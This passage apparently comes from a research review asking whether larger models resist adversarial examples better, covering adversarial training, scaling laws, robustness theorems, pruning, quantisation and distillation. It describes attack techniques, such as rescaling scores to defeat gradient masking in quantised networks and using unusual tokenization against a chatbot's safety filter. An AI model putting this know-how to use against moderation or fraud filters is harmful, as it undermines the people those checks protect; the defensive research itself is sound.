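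The dithering result also fits well with the tests on visible changes. Dithering breaks up the optimised pattern but leaves the picture grainy, an ordinary kind of corruption that the larger DINOv2 models handle better. Belousov and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models more easily tolerate the marks dithering leaves. On this account, size helps only after something else, such as dithering, has broken up the optimised pattern.

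### Adversarial training and computation

Adversarial training has a longer record than dithering. Its standard form comes from Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper describes training as a problem in two parts:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the parameters of the classifier *f*, *δ* for a change within the perturbation budget, and *L* for the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The inner part finds the change that maximizes the loss, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to make that worst loss small on average. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so researchers usually approximate it with about ten gradient steps, which makes training take roughly nine times as much computation.

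Madry's model had 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The best published figure had reached 71% by 2023, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Model size seemed to be part of the reason. Howe and colleagues cite 2019 work by Xie and Yuille that found deeper networks more robust, and later work that found the same for wider networks.

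Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 to measure how much additional computation improves robustness. They varied the training method and the model size, up to 266 million parameters. Among the best models at each level of computation, robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01.

At that rate, robust accuracy grows extremely slowly with computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies it by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. A hundred times as much would raise it to 62.8%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much. The last figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, because the paper gives the exponent to only two decimal places, but the increase would be enormous for any exponent that rounds to 0.01.

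Computation depends on training length and the number of attack steps as well as on model size. The number of parameters was still among the best predictors of robust accuracy, along with the choice of loss and the use of synthetic images generated by another model. Size mattered more when the team added a million synthetic images to the training data. With only the original images, a large model may not have enough examples to learn from.

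Details of the training method also made a large difference. The team tried to reproduce one published model but reached 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%, and did not find out why. That gap is bigger than the gain the formula predicts from using 100 times as much computation. The team usually trained each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

### A bigger model or more pictures?

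Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated size from data more carefully. They trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. One of their formulas for the loss under attack, given images of a fixed quality, is

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

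where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the results. A larger model shrinks only the first term and more images shrink only the second. If a model is already large for the amount of data, most of the remaining loss is in the other two terms, and making it larger still does little. *E* remains however much anyone spends, although better synthetic images lower it.

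For good images, under the formula, model size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, a developer would use a model about nine times as large and about 11 times as many images.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a model with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. A smaller model can therefore be harder to fool than a larger one trained with the same amount of computation. It also costs less to run, which matters for a company that has to check millions of pictures.

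With more computation, a larger network and 500 million training images, the team set a new record of 73.7% accuracy under attack. Before the attack, the model classified 93.7% of the test images correctly, so the attack succeeded on about 21% of those. That is far better than the near-total failure of undefended models, but the images are tiny and there are only ten classes.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks such results by testing defended image models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from it for the 8/255 limit, but only 30 ImageNet models for the 4/255 limit. None of the CIFAR-10 models dated from after 2024, which suggests that competition on the leaderboard has slowed, and larger training runs from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. On ImageNet too, larger models have generally had higher robust accuracy after adversarial training, according to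 earlier work that Zimmerli and colleagues cite.

### Attacked pictures that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their formulas that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or by their estimate some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The prediction goes far beyond anything tested, since the best model scored below 74%.

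To test whether the ceiling was real, three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model got wrong. The researchers were right about 64% of the time. If they had got all the other images right, their accuracy on all 10,000 would have been 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The same people did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions, so the pictures' small size alone does not explain the errors. In some cases the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced something that looked like a different animal or vehicle. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the four classifiers had recognised the original object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

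Such pictures aren't adversarial examples as defined here, because their true label has changed. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't change the true label is therefore wrong for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images, at least when the attacker targets a robust model. Changes that fool a robust network seem more likely to also fool people. When the invalid images are excluded, the record model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

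The estimate for people comes from only three members of the research team, who knew what the study was about. It is also generous, because nobody had designed the changes to fool people. But the results suggest that part of the remaining gap on this benchmark comes from the test itself, and that larger models could not close that part.

### Larger compressors did worse

In image compression, by contrast, larger models seem to be less robust. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 versions of ten neural codecs, which are networks that compress a picture into a small file and then rebuild it. It mostly used white-box attacks that made small changes to the original picture. The attacks tended to do more damage to larger codecs, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and average damage. A value of 1 would mean that every larger codec was damaged more than every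 smaller one.

Size may not be why the larger codecs were more vulnerable. Many of them are generative, meaning that they fill in plausible detail when they rebuild the picture, and these were among the most vulnerable. Design matters separately from size, since the generative codec QRes-VAE was easier to attack than ELIC, a non-generative codec of similar size. Within a family, the smaller versions usually also compress more heavily, which removes fine detail and often the attacker's changes too. The 47 versions also share only ten designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 47 separate designs would.

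The ranking of codecs also depended on whether the attacker tried to spoil the rebuilt picture or to make the compressed file much larger. The MBT-2018 family was among the hardest to attack in the first way and the easiest in the second.

Training a codec means balancing file size against how closely the rebuilt picture matches the original. A good codec has to keep fine detail, and it can't easily distinguish an attacker's pattern from the texture of grass or cloth. A classifier can ignore nearly all of that detail because it only has to choose a label, and a small shift in its scores does no harm unless it changes the top-scoring label.

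The two tasks also need different measures of success, because a codec's output can't be counted as right or wrong. Bychkov and colleagues compared the similarity of the original and altered pictures before and after compression, to see whether the codec had magnified the change. This measures the degree of damage instead of an attack success rate, so the result can't be compared with the figures for classifiers. It is a reason not to assume that extra parameters make every kind of network more robust, but it is weak evidence about classifiers used for moderation or fraud detection.

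## Why would a smaller model be more fragile?

Larger language and image models handle typos and visible changes better, and they gain more from adversarial training, but size alone gives little protection against optimised attacks. A good explanation of why small models are fragile should therefore also explain why large ones are so often fragile too.

### Room for a more complicated boundary

The oldest argument is about capacity, meaning how complicated a function a model can represent. Consider a filter that describes each message by two numbers, with legitimate messages at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and a spam message at (5, 0). A straight line at height 0.5 separates them. If an attacker can move any message by up to 0.8 in each direction, the filter must correctly classify a whole square around each one. The square around the spam reaches up to 0.8, while the squares around the legitimate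 messages reach down to 0.2. No straight line can pass above the spam square and below the other two, but a curve with a hump in the middle can. A filter limited to straight lines can therefore classify all three original messages correctly but can't be robust to this attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a neural network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. According to Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, the team's results on handwritten digits show a sharp threshold at around 200,000 parameters, where accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to about 90%. Accuracy reached about 95% at around three million parameters.

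Those networks had received adversarial training, which, unlike ordinary training, pushes a model to use its capacity for robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three networks in the usual way, one of them ten times as wide as another, and all three learned simpler boundaries than robustness required. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, produced a more complicated boundary and was much harder to fool. This fits the measured trends well, since a model can't benefit from extra capacity it doesn't use.

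Researchers disagree about whether robust boundaries are complicated. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) suggests that an ideal boundary would be fairly simple, and describes the boundaries of ordinary networks as overly complicated and very close to almost every training example. Both views could be right if the boundaries of ordinary networks bend in the wrong places.

### A lower limit on sensitivity

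Bubeck and Sellke proved a formal version of the capacity argument. Their theorem concerns a model's sensitivity (its Lipschitz constant), which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a model outputs −1 for one class and 1 for the other. If its sensitivity is 1, an attacker has to move an input by at least 2 to change the output from one to the other. If the sensitivity is 12, a move of 0.17 might be enough.

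The theorem applies to a model with *p* parameters that closely fits *n* noisy training examples, each made up of *d* numbers. The model's sensitivity must then be at least about

√(*nd*/*p*)

CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training photographs, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so *d* is 3,072 and *nd* is about 154 million.

| Parameters | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|
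| 1 million | about 12 |
| 10 million | about 4 |
| 154 million | about 1 |

The proof compares the chance that a single function fits the data with the number of functions the model can represent. When inputs have many dimensions, a function with low sensitivity gives almost the same output nearly everywhere, so it is unlikely to match a varied set of labels. The chance that one function with sensitivity *L* fits all *n* examples is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions. For a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula above.

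The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in such a way that low-sensitivity functions are nearly constant. This property, called isoperimetry, holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, for example. The theorem also assumes that some of the variation in the labels is unpredictable, that the model fits the training data closely enough to have memorised part of this noise, and that the parameters are limited in size. It uses squared error and Euclidean distance, on a scale where typical inputs lie about one unit apart, and it leaves out constants, so the figures in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

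Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a necessary condition for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. It rules out a model with a million parameters and a sensitivity of 1, but a model with 154 million parameters could still have a sensitivity of 1,000. A high sensitivity also doesn't prove that attackers can fool a model on real inputs, because the formula concerns only the model's steepest point, wherever that is. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit its data while its average slope is tiny.

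It is also unclear which value of *d* to use. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For the digits, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of roughly one to ten million parameters. That is close to the sizes at which Mądry's networks became robust. For ImageNet, they speculated that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as any model trained for robustness had at the time. But they also cited an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which, with 14 million images, would lower the requirement to 560 million. They weren't sure that such estimates suited their theorem, but if they do, the ImageNet prediction would be far too high.

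Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about how inputs are spread. The minimum sensitivity then falls to about √(*n*/*p*). For CIFAR-10 and a million parameters, that is 0.22, which is too low to rule out anything of interest. They also proved that sensitivity must be at least about *n*^(1/*d*) for a model of any size, which is about 3 with 50,000 examples and an effective dimension of ten. So no model can fit noisy examples closely and stay smooth if there are enough of them for the dimension.

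A developer can avoid the theorem's limit by stopping training before the model memorises noise. Compressing a large model into a small one, known as distillation, doesn't avoid it, because the small model's limit hardly changes. The theorem also doesn't directly cover new inputs under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that memorising noise can make a smooth model do worse on new attacked inputs than on attacked training examples. The paper's limits depend on the number of examples and the dimension but not on the number of parameters, so they don't settle whether larger models do better.

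### Patterns that predict well but break easily

A second explanation is that the weakness comes from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that classifiers use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. Some of these patterns, which they call "non-robust features", work well on ordinary images but are easy to alter. An attacker can change them to indicate another class without visibly changing the object.

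The team tested this with an unusual training set. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image that it got right, they chose a class at random and changed the image by at most 4/255 per value until the classifier assigned it to that class.
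3. They gave the altered image the label of the chosen class. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a second classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The second classifier reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. It should have failed if it had learned only from what people can see, so the invisible patterns that the attack inserted were real evidence about the class.

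Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to make models rely less on such patterns. These are the accuracies for two of the collections, averaged over the classes:

| | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, blurred or otherwise corrupted images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
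| Adversarial training, blurred or otherwise corrupted images | 45.8% | 60.9% |

The ordinary models scored almost zero under attack on all five collections, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. Non-robust features thus raise accuracy on clean images, so training a model only for accuracy favors their use.

The reason smaller models rely on fragile patterns also applies to larger ones, and it isn't clear whether larger models rely on them less. Mouton and colleagues tested only one network design. More capacity might let a model learn more of the sturdy patterns, but it might equally let it learn more of the fragile ones.

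*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a mechanism that could make smaller models more fragile. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, if three features are arrows in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart, moving one unit along the first arrow lowers the reading of each of the other two by half a unit. An attacker can therefore change one feature by pushing on another. With a third dimension, each arrow could have its own axis and the interference would disappear. But larger models also learn more features, and even the leading models still seem to pack them tightly. The paper therefore predicts that the problem will persist as models grow, and that size will help only weakly.

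The features explanation also has limits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", don't use predictive patterns at all but exploit blind spots specific to one set of parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are entangled with sturdy ones, as when small details accompany a visible shape. A model that stops using the fragile patterns may therefore lose some of the sturdy ones too.

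### Better data

Developers usually train large models on more data, so robustness attributed to size may come from the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite a 2018 theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues for a simple case in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. In that case, learning a robust classifier can take about √*d* times as many examples as learning an accurate one, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. If *d* is 3,072, the factor is about 55, so a task that needs 1,000 examples for accuracy could need about 55,000 for robustness.

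In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests on visible changes, models of the same CLIP design, which learn by matching pictures to captions, were almost always harder to fool when they had trained on a larger dataset. Image quality also seemed to matter. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images as the DINOv2 family but did not do quite as well as its largest member. DINOv2's developers had selected their images carefully, while SigLIP's came from a web collection.

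But the number of images explained little once Zimmerli's team controlled for model size. The team did not include image quality in their fit, and it could still explain part of the gap between large and small models.

The Pythia language models offer a cleaner test of size because they all learned from the same text. Without adversarial training, the larger ones weren't consistently harder to fool. We would expect this if large models in other comparisons got some of their advantage from their data, although chance could also have hidden a small effect of size.

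More data can also increase the size a model needs. In Bubeck and Sellke's formula, doubling the number of training examples (*n*) means doubling the number of parameters (*p*) to keep the same minimum sensitivity, provided the model still memorises noise.

### Wider margins and higher accuracy

Larger models also tend to give the right answer a bigger lead over the wrong ones. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) uses this to explain why the outputs of larger language models generally changed less when the researchers altered the input. However, the larger models' scores for correct answers could fluctuate more.

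A more confident model is harder to fool only if the right label's lead in score grows faster than the model's sensitivity to changes in the input. Suppose the right label leads by 2 points and a unit change in the input can reduce that lead by at most 10. An attacker then needs a change of at least 0.2. If a larger model has a lead of 4 and the same sensitivity, the attacker needs at least 0.4. But if a model doubles its lead by doubling all its scores, its sensitivity doubles too, and the minimum change is still 0.2.

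Accuracy on unaltered inputs may explain some apparent effects of size. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) compared how well image models coped with changes in the scale of a picture. The number of parameters alone explained 37% of the differences between models. Accuracy and size together explained 79%, but size added only about a tenth of a percentage point to what accuracy explained alone.

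These were changes of scale rather than attacks, and accuracy alone doesn't stop an attacker. The ordinary medical models were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones but failed almost completely under attack.

### More pixels for the attacker to change

Larger image models often take larger pictures, which may cancel some of the benefit of their size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on pictures prepared at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The networks classified vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or artificial scenes according to which of ten image generators had made them. They had four designs, and each network had either no defence or one of three. The team then attacked the networks with full access to their parameters.

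For each network, they measured the mean squared change per colour value enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, this change fell by a factor of from about six to more than 20 between the lowest resolution and the highest.

How serious that looks depends on the measure of distance. The following figures, converted from the team's results, are for an adversarially trained ResNet50 on the food pictures:

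| Pixels a side | Typical change per colour value, in steps of 255 | Total Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

The change to each value became smaller and so harder to see, but there were 39 times as many values to change, and the total distance grew. The change per value is probably the better guide, because the distance between two different pictures also grows with the number of pixels.

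Several theorems seem to explain this, but at least one relies on a condition that real images don't meet. Shafahi and colleagues proved that when inputs are spread fairly smoothly over a high-dimensional cube, almost every input ends up close to one that the classifier labels differently as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images aren't spread this way. Each class occupies a tiny part of the cube, and that part shrinks very quickly as resolution rises. When they put their measurements into the theorem, it gave a minimum probability below zero, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. Adversarial examples did become easier to make at higher resolutions, but the cause is still unknown. It could be geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

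The team also proved that as the number of dimensions grows, a targeted attack, which forces one particular wrong label, needs hardly any more distortion than an attack that forces any wrong label. The proof assumes the same unrealistic distribution of inputs, but in the experiments the extra distortion did shrink as resolution rose.

Among the undefended networks, the largest design, based on CLIP, was the easiest to fool in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and resolution. It also differed from the others in its training, so this is weak evidence that size hurts. The CLIP-based network resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet it too became easier to fool as resolution rose, so the size of the network's own input can't fully explain the effect of resolution. Higher-resolution pictures may give the attacker finer patterns to work with.

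If Bubeck and Sellke's formula holds, increasing image size from 64 to 400 pixels a side could require up to 39 times as many parameters to keep the same minimum sensitivity. The increase would be smaller if most of the added pixels carry little new information.

### Gradients work at any size

An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute its gradient, whether the model has a million parameters or a hundred billion. The gradient can then guide the attack, as it did in the very effective attack on a linear classifier. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that a network's decision boundary is usually far from an image in random directions but can be very close in well-chosen ones, which is why this guidance matters.

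A weak attack can make a larger network look more robust than it is. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted simple gradient attacks better because their gradients were smaller. But they were more vulnerable to a stronger attack that searched for the best change to the input, so the paper concluded that the extra capacity had brought no real robustness. Later work found that wider networks do better after adversarial training, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

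### Larger models can read stranger text

The same sentence can be split into tokens in many ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on text split in unusual ways. On questions in several languages, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 14.7% of its score and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 10.8%. On mathematical problems, the losses were 21.1% and 16.2%, although the two models did about equally well on normally split text.

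This helps a moderation classifier, since a model that can read a disguised insult is more likely to block it. For a chatbot behind a weaker safety filter, it can be the weakness that the UK AI Security Institute described. Making the chatbot larger without improving the filter could therefore make the whole system easier to attack.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some theorems about model size concern in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from labelled examples in its prompt. The foundation models for tables used in fraud research work similarly. Researchers usually test such learning by mislabelling some of the examples. Mislabelling is closer to poisoning than to evasion, so these results are only indirectly relevant to adversarial examples.

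Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, proved that robustness grows with size in a highly simplified, single-layer language model that learns to fit straight-line relationships. They measured size by *m*, the dimension of each attention head, the part of the model that decides which examples to draw on. The shift in the task that the model can safely tolerate grows at least in proportion to √*m*, so a model with heads four times as large is guaranteed to tolerate twice the shift. This shift is a change in the relationship the model has to learn, rather than a small edit to one input. The proof also assumes that the model becomes less sensitive as *m* grows, which is a large part of what one would want it to show.

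They then tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters, recording the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, that share rose from 44% to 59% as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more wrong labels than the 7-billion-parameter model, 60% compared with 57%. The figures above 50% are hard to interpret, because the paper describes flipping at most half of the labels.

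Across all 21 models, the tolerated share had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on clean prompts. The test's design creates part of this correlation, because a model that starts below 70% accuracy scores near zero however little the wrong labels affect it.

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect greater depth to help. In its simplified setting, a model with more layers can fit the examples in finer steps, so misleading ones affect it less.

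Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, proved nearly the opposite in two other simplified settings. A small model has room only for the most important features. A larger one covers more, which helps if the task needs them but picks up more noise if it doesn't. In one of the settings, a larger model that covers *k* extra features, all useless, has an additional error of about *k*/*M* times the combined strength of the signal and the noise, where *M* is the number of examples in the prompt. With 16 examples and eight useless features, the additional error is about half the combined strength.

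Their tests on Llama models of several sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, supported this. As they flipped more labels, the large models lost much more accuracy than the small ones, which relied less on the examples.

The two sets of test results can both be right because the tests measure different things. Suppose that flipping 30% of the labels takes a large model from 95% accuracy to 75%, and a small one from 74% to 69%. The large model is more robust by Zhang and colleagues' measure, because it stays above 70%. It is more fragile by Shi and colleagues' measure, because it loses 20 points while the small model loses five.

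## Can a small classifier be made robust?

Training can make a small classifier much harder to fool, but on the standard image test, attacks still fool good small networks on about a third of the images they normally classify correctly. Companies keep moderation filters and fraud detectors small because these systems have to check every input while a user or a shop waits, and nearly all inputs are harmless.

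A language model does about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads. Suppose a platform receives 100 million 50-token posts a day, and one chip sustains 100 trillion calculations a second. A filter with four billion parameters would need about five chips, and one with 400 billion would need about 460.

Developers shrink a large model in three main ways. Pruning removes parameters that seem to matter little. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.

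### Pruning

*Adversarial Pruning* (2024) reran published methods for pruning adversarially trained networks, then attacked the results with AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. These are robust accuracies for ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters:

| Weights removed | HARP | Smallest weights, same share from each layer | Smallest weights, share varies by layer |
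|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.4% | 39.7% | 42.2% |
| 95% | 45.7% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| 99% | 45.5% | 30.0% | 37.0% |

HARP chooses which weights to remove, and how many from each layer, by their effect on robustness. Its network had a robust accuracy of 49.5% before pruning, and removing 99% of the weights lowered that by only four percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 81.3% to 83.1%. Together, these changes raised the attack success rate from 39% to 45%.

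A network with 1% of its weights left isn't necessarily much faster, though, because ordinary hardware gains little speed when the removed weights are scattered. Developers therefore often remove whole filters, which are groups of weights that each detect one pattern. Removing 90% of the network this way with HARP reduced robust accuracy to 41.6%.

Several of the methods had scored higher in their original papers because their inventors tested them with weaker attacks. One method's accuracy under attack was 49.3% in its original paper but 42.9% against AutoAttack.

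Starting with a large network and pruning it seems to help. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes two studies in which pruned networks were significantly more robust than compact networks of comparable size. A network may need more capacity to learn a robust boundary than to store one. The same review reports contradictory results for pruning without adversarial training, but the two studies that found a benefit did not test against the strong multi-step attack that most researchers use.

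Training a network to be easy to prune can make it easier to fool. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains this by how each layer stretches its input. Suppose one layer stretches two directions by a factor of 1 each, and another stretches them by 1.4 and 0.2, so that the squares add up to 2 in both layers. A developer can drop the second layer's weak direction with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker who pushes along its strong direction gets 40% more effect than in the first layer. If the strong directions of ten such layers lined up perfectly, the effect would be about 29 times as large, though real layers rarely line up so well.

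In their experiments, networks trained to be compressible were easier to attack, even with adversarial training, and so were their pruned versions. But when heavily pruned, these networks kept more of their accuracy and robustness than a network that hadn't been trained to be compressible. A developer who needs a very small model may have to accept some loss of robustness.

### Quantisation and gradients that disappear

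Quantised models have often looked more robust than the originals, sometimes only because the attack stopped working properly. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, as it is for decision trees.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied an extreme form of quantization in which every parameter is either −1 or 1. A standard attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero but left a 1-bit version at 27%, or 18% when the attack had 20 random starting points. Attacks prepared on the ordinary network fooled the 1-bit one more often than attacks aimed at it directly, which suggests that the direct attacks understated its vulnerability.

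One cause was that the 1-bit networks produced probabilities too close to 1. The attack follows a slope proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right label. If there are only two labels and the right one scores 40 points higher, 1 − *p* is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which the computer rounds to zero. Dividing all the scores by 20 reduces the gap to 2 points and raises 1 − *p* to 0.12, without changing which label scores highest. With this kind of rescaling, the attacks succeeded almost every time.

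Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a cleaner comparison on networks that read brain signals and work out which of four movements a person is imagining. Such networks have to run on small, low-power devices. For one design, under the same white-box attack:

| Version | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% | 60% |
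| 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% | 61% |
| Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% | 60% |
| 70% of the weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% | 8% |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. Direct attacks on the 8-bit version worked slightly better than attacks prepared on the original, so the 8-bit version's gradients were still usable. The network in the last row was hard to fool only because it barely used the signal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

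On a small commercial device, the 8-bit version of one design took twice as long to run as the original because some steps still ran in 32 bits, but a second design ran 26% faster in 8 bits.

Evidence on text is more favourable to quantisation but weaker. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) found that quantised versions of BERT, an older language model, kept more accuracy under three word-replacement attacks. *GenoArmory* (2025) found something similar for models that process DNA, and suggests that quantisation disturbs the small score differences one of its attacks uses to rank words. If so, an attacker could rank the words on the full-precision model and send the resulting input to the quantised one. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier finding that 8-bit networks on small devices were more robust, because that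 finding relied on existing attacks that nobody had adapted to those networks.

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared quantisation, pruning and distillation on a larger language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Quantised versions kept 97% to 99% of the original's robustness score, pruned versions 73% to 93%, and distilled versions 79% to 84%. The score measures performance on noisy and unfamiliar text from fixed test sets, not on attacks adapted to each model.

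### Distilling from a robust teacher

Ordinary distillation copies what a large model does on ordinary inputs. Robust distillation also copies how it responds to attacked ones. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compared several versions on CIFAR-10. In the most successful of the earlier methods, training goes roughly like this:

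1. The developer picks a large network that has already had adversarial training. This is the teacher, and it doesn't change.
2. For each training image, a program takes ten gradient steps to find a change of at most 8/255 that makes the small network, the student, disagree with the teacher as much as possible.
3. Both networks classify the attacked image, and each gives a probability for every class.
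4. The program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeats this over 200 passes through the data.

The main part of the loss in steps 2 and 4 is

*L* = Σ *t* × ln(*t*/*s*)

where *t* and *s* are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a class, and the sum runs over all classes. If the teacher says 70% cat and 30% dog and the student says 40% and 60%, the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. It is zero when they agree. Another term encourages the two networks' outputs to shift in the same way as the image changes.

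A ResNet-18 student reached 53.5% robust accuracy when it learned from a teacher four times as large, which had 46 million parameters and 56.9% robust accuracy. The same network reached 40.9% with ordinary adversarial training and 46.5% with TRADES, a stronger version of that method and the best alternative tested at that size. Learning from a teacher didn't seem to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A student of a similar teacher got 85.3% of them right, compared with 82.7% for TRADES.

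More training data can help as much. Lee and Chung list two networks of about the student's size among their possible teachers. These networks had trained with synthetic images and reached 55.5% and 58.5%, while the students trained on only the original 50,000 photographs.

Using a more robust teacher can also make the student less robust. The most robust teacher, Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network with 73.7% robust accuracy, produced students with only 42% to 45% under the six earlier methods, below TRADES. This teacher was so confident that changes that confused the student also affected the teacher on only 20% of the training images, compared with 98% for the teacher that produced the best student. Giving more weight to images where the teacher was less confident raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.3%, although these runs also averaged the student's parameters over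 the later part of training, which may explain some of the gain.

The student's size matters too. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained each of four designs 60 times and counted the training images that every run got wrong under attack. For MobileNet-V2, a compact design, the count was 8,979 of 50,000 images, compared with 1,559 for the largest network. They proved, in a simplified model, that a teacher that is confident about such images pushes the student to memorise random noise in them. A teacher that is unsure about them does less damage. They advise choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on the images the student can't learn, which can't be judged from the teacher's own robustness.

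### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for a classifier of any size. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since someone may always find a better attack.

Suppose *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If *p* is above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

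*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 90%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28 and *R* is 0.32.

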